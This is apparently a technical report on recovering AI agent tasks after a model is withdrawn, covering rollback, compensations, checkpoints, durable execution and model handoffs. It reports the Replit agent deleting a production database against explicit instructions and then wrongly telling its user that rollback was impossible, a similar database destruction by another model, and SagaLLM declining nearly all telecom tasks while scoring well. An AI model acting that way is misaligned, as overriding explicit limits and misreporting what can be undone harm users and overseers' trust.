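Perera and colleagues illustrate the last step with a team of agents that edits a reservation. One agent changes the flight and the hotel, and another then charges a change fee. If the hotel change fails permanently, RAC restores the original flight, and the fee agent reads what happened and doesn't charge the fee.

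RAC always rolls back everything. Perera and colleagues reason that once retries and alternatives have failed, a partial rollback is unlikely to save the task. That makes sense when a tool has failed, but less so when the model has been withdrawn, because the airline and the hotel are working normally. If a train runs from the airport to the hotel, a full rollback cancels a usable trip.

### Planning the cancellations in advance

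*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) takes the opposite approach and has a model plan the whole task before the agent books anything. In its example, a traveller has $5,000 for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. A model proposes itineraries, the traveller chooses one, and the system turns it into five bookings, each with its own cancellation. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier bookings that the failure affects, the model revises that part of the plan, and the traveller approves the new version.

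To find the affected bookings, SagaLLM stores dependencies as triples (*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *c*ᵢⱼ), meaning that operation *o*ⱼ depends on *o*ᵢ under condition *c*ᵢⱼ. For example, the Berlin hotel depends on the flight under the condition that the flight lands before check-in. If the flight is cancelled, the system follows the links to every operation that depends on it.

Chang and Geng keep these records outside the model because models lose track of constraints when plans change. They asked Claude 3.7 to replan a family's Thanksgiving dinner after one relative's flight was delayed by three hours. The new schedule broke the instructions in four ways. It left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive to the airport, cut the time for side dishes and set dinner half an hour late.

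Planning ahead helps if the model may be withdrawn. Once the traveller has approved the five bookings, the remaining steps are written down, so ordinary code could finish booking the trip as long as prices and availability hold. RAC's agents usually have no such plan. SagaLLM has one but still needs a model to check and revise it, so any surprise after the withdrawal would stop the process.

### Test results

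Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent built in LangGraph, a common agent framework. They also tested the LangGraph agent with added instructions on how to recover. For tasks whose failures the prompt did not mention, they wrote three new problems and ran each one three times per method. The table gives the number of successes out of three, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 second:

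| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail briefly | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail for good | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Book three people's flights when the third booking always fails | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The group booking task is the closest to the travel example, because the agent has to cancel two good bookings when the third fails. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini and in none with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. Perera and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's worse results on some tasks to hallucinations, but three runs with each model are too few to show that it was worse at this one. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a one in five chance that both successes came from the Gemini runs.

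A clean rollback of the group booking takes two cancellations, but the results list 15 for RAC. The agent probably kept rebooking after each rollback. With a $40 fee per cancellation, the 15 cancellations would have cost $600.

SagaLLM did worst when Perera and colleagues removed its limits on tokens and replanning. On the task with permanent machine failures, it went through ten rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because they could not get the published code to run, received no reply from its developers, and tested a version they had repaired themselves.

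Both systems did well on an existing benchmark of simulated customer service, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent finished most of its tasks. The benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent declines the task without leaving side effects. On telecom problems, SagaLLM scored 100 per cent and RAC 99 per cent, but RAC finished 99 per cent of the tasks while SagaLLM finished only 2 per cent and declined nearly all the rest. The RAC paper also reports its results on the original Thanksgiving problem inconsistently, giving RAC three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

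In all these tests, the tools failed while the model kept working. The results show how well RAC handles a broken booking system, but they are little evidence of how it would handle the model's withdrawal.

### Recovery that needs the missing model

RAC and SagaLLM can both call a model during recovery. If that model is the thing that was lost, those calls fail too.

Ordinary agent frameworks also depend on the model to recover from errors. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents turns a tool's error into a message to the model, and a Google plugin retries a failed tool up to three times while giving the model guidance on what went wrong. The agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) has a rollback tool that returns it to an earlier state along with a lesson about its mistake. But the model has to request the rollback and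 give a reason, so the tool goes unused if the model is withdrawn.

RAC is easier to rescue, because much of it is ordinary code:

| Part of RAC | Works without a model? |
|---|---|
| Logging tool calls and results | Yes |
| Retrying after a recognised error code | Yes |
| Judging an unfamiliar error | No |
| Finding an alternative tool | No |
| Sorting completed actions for rollback | Yes |
| Choosing a compensation declared in the code or the tool's definition | Yes |
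| Choosing a compensation by prompting a model | No |
| Filling in inputs by a declared rule | Yes |
| Filling in inputs by prompting a model | No |
| Deciding what to do after the rollback | No |

An agent's developer can declare each tool's compensation in the agent's code and specify where the compensation's inputs come from. For example, the code can pair "book flight" with "cancel flight" and take the confirmation number from the airline's reply. Alternatively, the tool's maker can add the compensation's name to the tool's definition under the Model Context Protocol, so that every agent using the tool can find it. But the published format for these definitions has room only for the name, so RAC would still prompt a model to find the confirmation number before calling "cancel flight".

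So only declarations that cover both the compensation and its inputs remain usable after a withdrawal. Perera and colleagues tested such declarations on three problems other than the group booking. Runs with hand-written declarations averaged between three and six compensations each, and all nine succeeded. This suggests that the declarations work, at least while a model handles the rest of the task.

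A developer who doesn't want to write declarations for every tool can have the model work out how to undo each step before the model is withdrawn. In Colombo and Pace's account of the usual procedure, the system stores each compensation as soon as its step succeeds. The runtime could do the same when the hotel confirms the room. If no declaration exists, the runtime would ask the model which tool cancels the booking and what inputs that tool needs, check the answer against the tool's definition, and save the complete request. The request would then be available after the withdrawal, though the model may still have chosen badly.

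RAC's order of steps also needs a small change. It prompts a model for an alternative tool before it rolls anything back, and its published pseudocode doesn't catch an error from that prompt. A 404 there could end the recovery with both bookings still in place. Once the circuit breaker opens, the runtime should skip every step that needs a model and go straight to the rollback if the task's rules require one.

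### Tools with no known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations have no opposite. There is no "unprint" command, for example, and an agent that raised an error every time it printed a line would be useless. They acknowledge that the rule is a simplification and leave better rules to future work.

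The assumption is wrong for irreversible effects, which matter most. If the agent had already emailed the traveller's aunt, RAC would cancel the hotel and the flight, skip the email and report a finished rollback, even though the aunt would still expect a car on Friday.

A withdrawal can make this worse. Suppose the developer hasn't declared a way to cancel the hotel, so RAC prompts the withdrawn model for one. If the code treats the failed prompt as "none found", it will class the booking as harmless. The rollback will then appear to succeed, but the traveller will still have a $300 room and no flight.

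Rollback would be safer if it relied on each tool's effect class, with an extra label for tools that have no side effects so that printing causes no false alarms. The rollback report should list each irreversible action and the people it reached, so that somebody can send a correction. It should also list any unlabeled tool until a person has checked it.

### When a compensation fails

Cancellations can fail too. In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. In Case A, the hotel cancellation comes first. If the hotel's system is down for the evening, RAC doesn't go on to cancel the flight, and the airline's free cancellation period runs out. The traveller then loses $420 because of a fault in a $300 booking. The rollback should record the failure, continue with any compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one, and retry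 the hotel cancellation later.

Microsoft advises developers to treat the rollback as a long task of its own. The system records its progress so that it can resume where it stopped, and each step is safe to repeat. If repeated attempts fail, the system moves the request to a separate queue and alerts a person with the reason.

If a cancellation times out, the runtime has to look up the booking before it tries again, just as it would if a booking request timed out. Repeating a cancellation is usually harmless, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice. Each compensating action therefore needs its own log entry and idempotency key.

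A compensation can also arrive too early. In Case B, the runtime has no confirmation that the hotel received its request. If it sends a cancellation immediately, the hotel may reply that it has no such booking. The original request, delayed in a queue, may then arrive and book the room. Compensations are meant for completed steps, so the runtime has to resolve an unknown outcome before trying to reverse the step, unless the hotel records the cancellation and rejects the late request.

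Finally, someone may want to reverse a compensation. Colombo and Pace found that many formal models allow compensations to have their own compensations, although real examples are rare. In the travel example, this would mean booking the flight again at the current price.

### Expired credentials

A runtime may have the instructions for cancelling a flight but no longer have permission to do it. Suppose a traveller gives the agent access to their airline account for two hours. The model is withdrawn in the first hour, and the traveller decides the next morning to cancel. The free cancellation period is still running, but the airline's system rejects the runtime's request because the permission has expired.

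Short-lived permissions are good security practice, but they can prevent a pipeline from undoing an agent's completed steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent should hold only unexpired permissions that everyone above it in the chain of delegation also holds. The design includes rollback as one of six ways to intervene in an agent's work. If the runtime uses the agent's own permissions for the rollback, it fails as soon as they expire.

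Extending all of the agent's permissions would fix this but would also keep a broader set of powers active. A narrower option is a second credential that can only cancel this task's bookings and expires at the final refund deadline. This fits Tallam's rule that authority may shrink but never grow as one party passes it to another. Where a service offers no such permission, the log should name a person who can sign in and cancel the bookings.

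Researchers have hardly studied this problem. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found only 27, about 6 per cent, that expose any rollback mechanism. None of the 27 measures whether rollback still works after permission has lapsed. The 6 per cent figure does not describe products on the market, because the survey is, in Ding and colleagues' description, a map of the field rather than a census, and it includes benchmarks and older theoretical papers that had little reason to offer rollback.

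### When others have already acted

Each step of a saga takes effect before the whole task is complete, so other people can act on a booking that the runtime later cancels. Microsoft uses the database term *dirty read* for this. The traveller's partner might see the hotel in a shared calendar and buy $120 theatre tickets for the same night. Cancelling the hotel would then cost the household $160, although the log still lists the cost as $40.

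When programs undo actions, one reversal can force another. Colombo and Pace call this the domino effect and give an example in which €100 is transferred into an account and then €90 is transferred out. If the first transfer fails, the account may not hold enough for the second, which then fails too. RAC handles part of the problem by undoing dependent actions first, but it builds its dependency graph from its own log, which doesn't include the theatre tickets.

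Two of Microsoft's countermeasures suit an agent that may lose its model. One is to mark unfinished work as provisional. If the calendar entry reads "hotel, not yet final", the partner knows to wait. The other is to read the current value again before changing it. If the partner has added a night to the hotel booking, the saved cancellation would also remove that night, so the runtime should stop and alert a person.

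### The Replit database

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The case shows what can happen when people depend on a model to tell them whether an action can be undone, although no model was withdrawn.

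The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of an article by the news site The Register, quotes Lemkin's posts from the time. By his account, the agent told him that the deletion couldn't be undone, because rollback didn't cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. On 19 July he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

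News reports differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered it "manually". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back, which his later post contradicts, and that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. The Stack quoted documentation stating that a rollback included "any database changes" and affected the user's entire development environment. So the correct answer was probably already in the documentation when the agent gave the wrong one.

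It is unclear why the agent got this wrong. Lemkin thought it might have made the answer up or not known about the feature. The agent also called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what caused an error. Masad later announced several changes, including automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

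If the model had been withdrawn right after the deletion, Lemkin would have lost a source of bad advice, but a person with the documentation could still have restored the data. The developer should therefore keep instructions for each tool that people can read without the agent, covering how to undo its effects, where the backups are and how long they last.

A backup may still not be enough. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data. Even a complete restore doesn't reverse effects outside the database. If a shop restores last night's database, the bank still has this morning's card payments but the shop has lost the orders they paid for, and somebody has to match the two by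 hand.

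## Saving progress and resuming later

If the flight leaves in three weeks and the traveller still wants to go, it makes more sense for the runtime to keep both bookings than to cancel the trip. It can save a copy of the unfinished task, called a *checkpoint*, and resume from it when a model becomes available. In Case A the runtime is still running after the model has gone, so it can write a final checkpoint. In Case B it has only what it saved before the crash.

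### What a checkpoint must contain

| Part | Travel example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory: the instruction, the model's replies and the tool results | The traveller's request and both confirmations | The resumed agent starts planning from nothing |
| Plan | Rent a car, then send the email | The next model has to infer what remains |
| Files | A draft itinerary | The conversation refers to a file that no longer exists |
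| Position in the intent log | Entry 2, the hotel | The runtime can't tell which actions came after the checkpoint |
| Versions of the model, the prompt and the tools | Fable 5, version 14 of the standing instructions | Nobody notices that the resumed agent works differently |

If the agent has no written plan, the runtime can get one by requiring the model to list the remaining steps with every booking request.

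The checkpoint should hold only a position in the log, and the log should be stored separately. If the runtime restored an old copy of the log along with everything else, the hotel's entry would disappear while the room stayed booked. Wu, Li and colleagues describe an agent that creates a cloud credential and fails before saving the credential's identifier. After a restore, the agent creates a second credential, and the first stays active but untracked. With a separate log, the runtime can read every entry after the saved position and add the results to the conversation before a model decides anything.

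A checkpoint can store only evidence of the airline and hotel bookings, such as a confirmation number, so the runtime has to check that this evidence still holds before it continues. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, checks the recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes after each restore in its tests, and lets the model act only once they match. The equivalent for the trip is to look up both bookings.

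A save can fail halfway, so Inspect, the British testing framework, writes a small record file last and treats any checkpoint without that file as invalid. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the agent's messages, chosen directories and the history of events, but not running programs or unfinished tool calls. By default, Inspect logs a warning and continues if a save fails. That suits an evaluation, which can be rerun, but an agent that spends money should stop. Inspect has a setting to end the run after a single failed save.

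### Files and running programs

The travel agent's own state is mostly conversation. An agent that writes software also depends on files, installed packages and programs running in the background. But many frameworks save only the conversation.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that omission. For each of three agents, they took 100 tasks the agent had solved undisturbed and crashed its sandbox (the closed environment where it runs commands) once per task at a random point. The table gives the share of tasks that still ended correctly. Terminal-Bench tasks involve many shell commands and background programs, while SWE-bench tasks mostly change source files.

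| Restored after the crash | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers replayed recorded model replies, so the agents couldn't adapt to the damage. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, they used a live model instead. When only the conversation was restored, this raised the success rate from 6 to 28 per cent, presumably because the model rebuilt some of what was missing. When the files were restored too, the success rate was lower with the live model than with the recording, at 34 per cent against 48. The live model's attempts at repair sometimes moved the sandbox further from the state the task needed.

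The Crab system works below the agent, at the operating-system level. It watches which files and processes each step changes, and saves a checkpoint only when something has changed. Up to 87 per cent of steps needed no checkpoint. Crab does most of the saving while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so tasks with one crash took at most 1.9 per cent longer than tasks with none. *Planarian* (2026) and *DeltaBox* (2026) describe other systems that save files and running processes together.

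If the sandbox crashes during a command from an agent that runs outside it, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again. This is harmless if the command compiles a program, but rerunning a script that books a hotel could book a second room. Commands that act on outside services should therefore go through the intent log.

Restoring an agent's conversation without its files can be worse than restoring neither. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it got stuck, with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, agents that restored both conversation and files finished 87.8 per cent, and agents that never went back finished 62.2 per cent. Agents that restored only the conversation finished 43.9 per cent. Their directories still contained changes made after the point where the restored conversation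 ended.

One of their cases shows why a checkpoint in the middle of a task is useful. An agent had repaired a software library and then ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. An agent that carried on from there never got the original files back. Another, which restarted from the beginning after each failure, recovered the files every time but lost the repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met all the requirements. The agent with checkpoints went back to just before the catalogue program ran, kept the repairs and finished. The model decided when to go back in all these tests, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well checkpoints would work after a withdrawal, but mismatched copies would confuse a resumed agent for the same reason.

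Products already in use create such mismatches. Wu, Li and colleagues restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five systems. In 489 runs, the restored parts came from different moments, so a conversation might record that the tests had passed while the files dated from before the fix. All 489 involved Hermes or Cline, two agents that save project files. Cline lets its user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a service that copies a sandbox's files and memory in one snapshot, had no such cases.

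### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. In 1974 John W. Young published a formula for the best interval between checkpoints. Let *C* be the time one checkpoint takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval.

- Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the running time.
- A failure costs half an interval of repeated work on average, and there is one failure in every *M*, so repeated work takes up a share *T*/(2*M*).

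The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*CM*).

With *C* = 5 seconds and *M* = 200 hours, or 720,000 seconds, *T* is √7,200,000 ≈ 2,683 seconds, or about 45 minutes. Saving and repeated work together then take up about 0.37 per cent of the running time. The formula assumes that failures occur at random and that saving a checkpoint takes far less time than *M*.

In tests by Wu, Chang and colleagues, half of all checkpoints took about 0.1 seconds or less, and 99 per cent took no more than about a second. With *C* = 1 second, the interval falls to 20 minutes. When 64 sandboxes on one machine each saved a gigabyte of memory at once, a checkpoint took 47 seconds, which would raise the interval to about two and a quarter hours. A rough guess at *M* is good enough because the best interval grows only with the square root of *M*, so if the true figure is four times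 the guess, the best interval is twice the one calculated.

*M* should count only crashes, because after a withdrawal the runtime still has time to save.

The formula also assumes that the only harm in repeating work is lost time. The travel agent books the whole trip in a few minutes, so a 45-minute timer would never go off. Inspect's default trigger, a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, would probably never fire either. If the runtime crashed after the hotel booking with nothing saved, restarting could book a second flight and room for another $720. The runtime therefore has to save at every external effect, regardless of the timer. Between effects, while the model only reads and compares, Young's interval is a reasonable guide.

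A pipeline that saves a checkpoint at every effect can still be interrupted between the action and the save. Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the action came first, 90 of the 96 went wrong after the restart, usually because the agent repeated the action. When the save came first, 93 went wrong, usually because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. Checkpoints therefore can't replace the intent log, and the pipeline should save each one after recording the reply in that log.

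### Restoring a snapshot or replaying a record

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment, and the runtime resumes by loading it. *Durable execution* instead keeps a record of every result and runs the program again from the start, using the recorded results for everything that has already happened. Temporal, DBOS and Microsoft's Durable Functions are engines of this kind. After the hotel booking, a restart of the travel agent would go like this:

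1. The engine starts the agent loop with the traveller's original instruction.
2. The loop asks for the first decision. The engine finds the old reply, "book the flight", in its record and returns it without calling a model.
3. The loop books the flight. The engine returns the recorded confirmation number without contacting the airline.
4. The engine handles the hotel decision and the hotel booking in the same way.
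5. The loop asks for the third decision. The record ends here, so the engine makes a real model call.

If the model has been withdrawn, step 5 fails, but replaying steps 1 to 4 doesn't require a model. The replay returns the run to the point where the model became unavailable.

This works only if the record includes the model's replies. If the engine stored only the airline's and the hotel's answers and had a model make the decisions again, the model might book the hotel first or pick another flight, and the recorded answers would no longer match the requests. A strict engine would stop with an error, but one that didn't check for mismatches might give the loop a flight number as its hotel confirmation, or book the new flight in addition to the original. Nobody could regenerate the original replies either, because the model that produced them has been withdrawn.

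*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding in graphics processors can change a model's replies from one run to the next, even when its *temperature*, the degree of randomness in its choice of words, is set to zero. Restoring a complete snapshot doesn't prevent this variation either. When Wu, Li and colleagues restored E2B's snapshots and let the agent continue, 175 of 347 runs took a different path that could affect the outcome.

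Snapshots and replay can work together. If an agent runs inside its own sandbox, Crab may restore files that are newer than the agent's memory. Suppose the agent wrote "a" to a file and then added "b" in its last step. The restored file contains "ab", but the agent remembers only writing "a" and would add another "b". Crab therefore answers the agent's old requests with stored model replies and skips the resulting actions until the agent's memory matches the files.

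*Resume Means Resume* tested DBOS on a short task with an approval in the middle. The test killed the process while it waited for the approval, and a new process took over. The first step's effect happened only once, and a duplicate approval sent later changed nothing. However, DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long to act on the approval as LangGraph's ordinary checkpoint system.

Durable execution doesn't remove the need for idempotency keys. Temporal may run an external action more than once, and the developer has to supply the key. A crash after the hotel makes the booking but before the engine records it is still Case B.

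A durable execution engine also restarts interrupted runs automatically. Restate's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* argues that a checkpoint library can't do this because it stops when its process does, so somebody else has to notice the failure and restart the right run. Restate sells a durable execution engine, but the argument is sound. After a model is withdrawn, though, the engine should check the circuit breaker before it restarts any runs.

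### How a restored agent paid twice

Zheng and colleagues show that an agent can repeat a payment if restoring a checkpoint erases its record of the first one. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number, and the bank transfers the money. Then a service that should confirm the receipt sends a malformed reply, and the agent crashes. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The model requests the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

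They tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and a simulated bank that rejects repeated reference numbers. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten trials without one did. The bank's protection fails when the caller invents its own reference, because the restore removes the original from the conversation and the model can't reuse it. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, so the trials don't measure how often this happens in practice.

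Faults of this type seem to be common. Zheng and colleagues found at least 45 issue reports about repeated or stale tool effects across 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool would act only once.

With a separate log, the runtime can find the completed transfer after the restore and return the recorded receipt, but it first has to identify the new request as the same transfer. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second model compare the two, ignoring details that change from run to run, such as times and reference numbers. If the amount and recipient match, the agent gets the old result. Otherwise, the system blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng's team hasn't built this yet and expects the second model to make mistakes.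 For payments, a developer can do much of this comparison with ordinary code that checks the amount, recipient and task.

A restored agent may still hold a single-use approval that it has already used, so the service that accepts approvals should keep its own record of used ones.

### Six properties of a correct resume

Frameworks differ on what "resume" means, and a developer can't see the difference in the code. *Resume Means Resume* proposes six properties that a framework should have:

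| Property | What it means for the trip |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last saved state and does not redo earlier steps against the real airline |
| Effect exactly-once | The agent books one room, however often something interrupts the run |
| Fork determinism | If the traveller goes back and answers "no" where they first said "yes", the new branch follows the "no" |
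| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed data, such as a hotel price that isn't a number |
| Consume-once | One approval releases one payment, even if the message arrives twice |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. A second "yes" to the same question may be a duplicate message, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which it should carry out. The paper proves that if the two messages look identical, no framework can get both cases right. Every resume request therefore needs a field that identifies it as a repeat or a new branch.

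The paper tested five frameworks, with ordinary code in place of a model, and found that no two behaved alike. It counted the effects independently of each framework's own state.

- **LangGraph 1.2.9** saved a completed task's result and, after the test killed the process, did the task again. After an ordinary pause for approval it did not. It also saved malformed data without an error, and when a person went back and changed an answer from "yes" to "no", it followed the "yes" again.
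- **CrewAI 1.15.2** ran a completed step again after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation promises to resume "without re-running completed work". The framework's own counter showed the correct total, and only the independent count revealed the repeat. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the records looked right.
- **LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2** can repeat the work in a step that comes before a wait for a person. Its documentation warns developers about this.
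- **pydantic-graph 1.107.1** duplicated nothing, because after a crash in the middle of a step it couldn't load the file it had saved.
- **AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5** repeated nothing after a restore and rejected damaged state with an error. It leaves the storage to the developer.

The paper reports tests that killed the process after each of the task's five save operations in turn. LangGraph repeated completed work in all four cases where the task was unfinished, so its failure didn't depend on unlucky timing.

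The most worrying result for payments is that LangGraph can repeat an approved action when several processes resume the same paused task. After a long interruption, a scheduled job, a second server and an impatient traveller might all resume the task at about the same time. With two processes and one approval, LangGraph carried out the approved action twice in all ten repetitions. With sixteen processes that started together, it carried out the action sixteen times in every repetition. Over 400 test runs with two to sixteen processes, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. LangGraph's own records afterwards showed only one branch.

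This happens because LangGraph doesn't permanently mark the approval as used until the approved action has finished, so a slower action leaves more time for the approval to be reused. When the action took two seconds, as a hotel booking easily can, four resume requests that arrived within a second of each other all went through.

The remedy is to have one process claim the task in the shared database before anything runs. The database accepts only one claim per paused task, and every other process gets an error. The paper's add-on for LangGraph can do this. With the feature on, the action happened exactly once in all ten repetitions on both databases tested. The feature is off by default because a program that only reads a paused task would otherwise claim it by accident.

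These results cover the releases that were current on 16 July 2026. Frameworks change quickly, and two other LangGraph faults appeared in version 1.1 and were gone by 1.2.9. But the malformed data and the ignored "no" were present in all five LangGraph releases tested. By 11 August, CrewAI's documentation had reached version 1.15.16 and, according to Wu, Li and colleagues, still contained a promise not to repeat completed tasks. Version 1.15.2 came with a similar promise, so this doesn't settle how the newer release behaves. A team can test its own version by booking a room in the hotel's test system, killing the process, resuming it and counting the rooms booked.

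### Resuming after a gap of days

A checkpoint that was accurate when the runtime saved it may be wrong a week later. Wu, Li and colleagues express this with a function Γ(*s*, *W*), which is 1 if the assumptions in the saved state *s* hold in the outside world *W*, and 0 if they don't. Γ is 1 at the time of the checkpoint, but the runtime must recompute it on resuming because *W* may have changed. They found no general mechanism for this in the twelve systems they reviewed. In their example, an agent saves a list of employees who should receive confidential documents. One employee then leaves the company, and the restored agent keeps sending that person the documents.

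The June withdrawal lasted nineteen days. After such a gap, the trip would need these checks:

| Recheck | What may have changed | What the runtime should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and availability | The $150 rental car now costs $210, or is gone | Continue only within a limit the traveller has set |
| Permissions | The agent's access to the airline account has expired | Ask the account's owner for new access |
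| Approvals | The traveller agreed to a car at the old price | Ask again if the price, the dates or the supplier differ |
| Changes by others | The partner has added a night to the hotel booking | Read the booking again and correct the saved record |
| The task itself | The traveller has rented a car by hand, or no longer wants to go | Ask before doing anything |
| The model | The provider has retired it or changed how it behaves | Send a harmless test request and check the provider's notices |

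Ordinary code can do most of these checks before it calls a model. It should then add the results to the conversation with the date. Otherwise the model treats an old search result, such as "three cars available at $150", as current.

Words and phrases whose meaning depends on the date cause the same problem. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 of them in the agents' saved state, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If a checkpoint records that the traveller "flies tomorrow", a model that reads it nineteen days later cannot determine the flight date from it. The runtime should instead save "flies on 3 July", along with the exact version of any file or price list the agent relied on.

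The log entry for an approval should include the car, the price, the weekend and an end date, so code can check whether the approval still covers the new request.

The software may also have changed during the pause. CrewAI went from 1.15.2 to 1.15.16 in less than four weeks, and version 2 of pydantic-graph has no code for saving and loading runs. The six properties in *Resume Means Resume* don't cover whether a new release can read an old checkpoint. Inspect will not restore a sandbox if the list of saved directories has changed since the checkpoint. A team that expects long pauses should keep the old software version installed, or convert the saved tasks when it upgrades and test one of them before resuming the rest.

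Finally, the runtime has to check that the exact model named in the checkpoint still exists. It also has to check that the model still behaves as before, since Fable 5 was restored with a stricter filter. If the model is gone, a replacement has to continue from the saved conversation, but the software that serves the replacement may reject that conversation. *SecondChance* counts this rejection as a failed recovery, even though the replacement model never acted.

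## Continuing with a different model

After a withdrawal, a checkpoint is useful only if another model can continue from it. Transferring an unfinished task to another model is called a *handoff*, and the model that takes over is the *fallback model*. In the travel example, the fallback model has to rent a car and email the traveller without booking anything twice. It works from a conversation that the withdrawn model wrote, and it may not be able to read all of it.

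### What carries over

The runtime has its own copy of the traveller's instruction, the tool requests and both confirmations. Each provider expects these in its own format, so the runtime has to translate them.

Translation alone may not be enough. Google's Gemini 3 models attach an encrypted "thought signature" to their tool requests. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a call to Gemini 3 fails with a 400 error if the signature is missing from the first tool request in any step since the user's last message. If Claude made the flight and hotel requests, neither has a signature, and both came after the traveller's only message, so the call would fail. Google offers a placeholder value that skips the check for histories from other models, but strongly discourages inserting tool requests that Gemini didn't make.

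Switching models often loses the old model's reasoning, even when both models come from the same company. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out which Claude models can read each other's thinking blocks. Under the current rules, Opus 4.8, the replacement Anthropic recommended in June, can't read Fable 5's blocks, and the API drops them without an error. The runtime should still keep them, because Fable 5 can read them if it comes back. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse each other's reasoning, but the API leaves it out when a conversation moves to another model family.

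Changing accounts can cause the same loss. Blocks from the newest Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so a customer who moves to a new account may lose the reasoning even if the model stays the same. Sometimes the whole request fails, as Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) reported at LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests among providers. Follow-up requests to OpenAI models failed when the software sent them under another organisation's key, because the encrypted reasoning belonged to the first organisation. The runtime should be ready to resend such a request without the reasoning.

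A request's settings can also make the new model perform worse without causing an error. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Fable 5 thinks before it answers even if the request doesn't mention thinking, but Opus 4.8 does so only if the request turns thinking on. If the same defaults applied in June, a runtime that changed only the model's name from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 got a less capable model with thinking off. Other settings do cause an error. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects the reasoning effort "none".

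Instructions written for one model can cause problems on another. Several recent Claude models refuse to write out their internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in a tool's input among the common causes of such refusals. The "purpose" argument suggested earlier for the intent log should therefore ask for a short explanation of the choice, which Anthropic permits.

Developers may also want to give the fallback model new standing instructions. On Claude models that check the conversation's history, changing the existing instructions, the tool list or an earlier message invalidates later thinking blocks, and the request may fail with a 400 error. Putting the new instructions in a message at the end of the conversation avoids this.

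Finally, the conversation has to fit in the new model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once, which varies between models. OpenAI recommends keeping at least 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) free for reasoning and output. The first call after a switch also costs more than usual. Providers save money on long conversations by caching the part they have already processed, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache. Anthropic compensates customers for this cost using a code that comes with a refusal, so a 404 presumably doesn't qualify.

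### Coding tasks that changed hands

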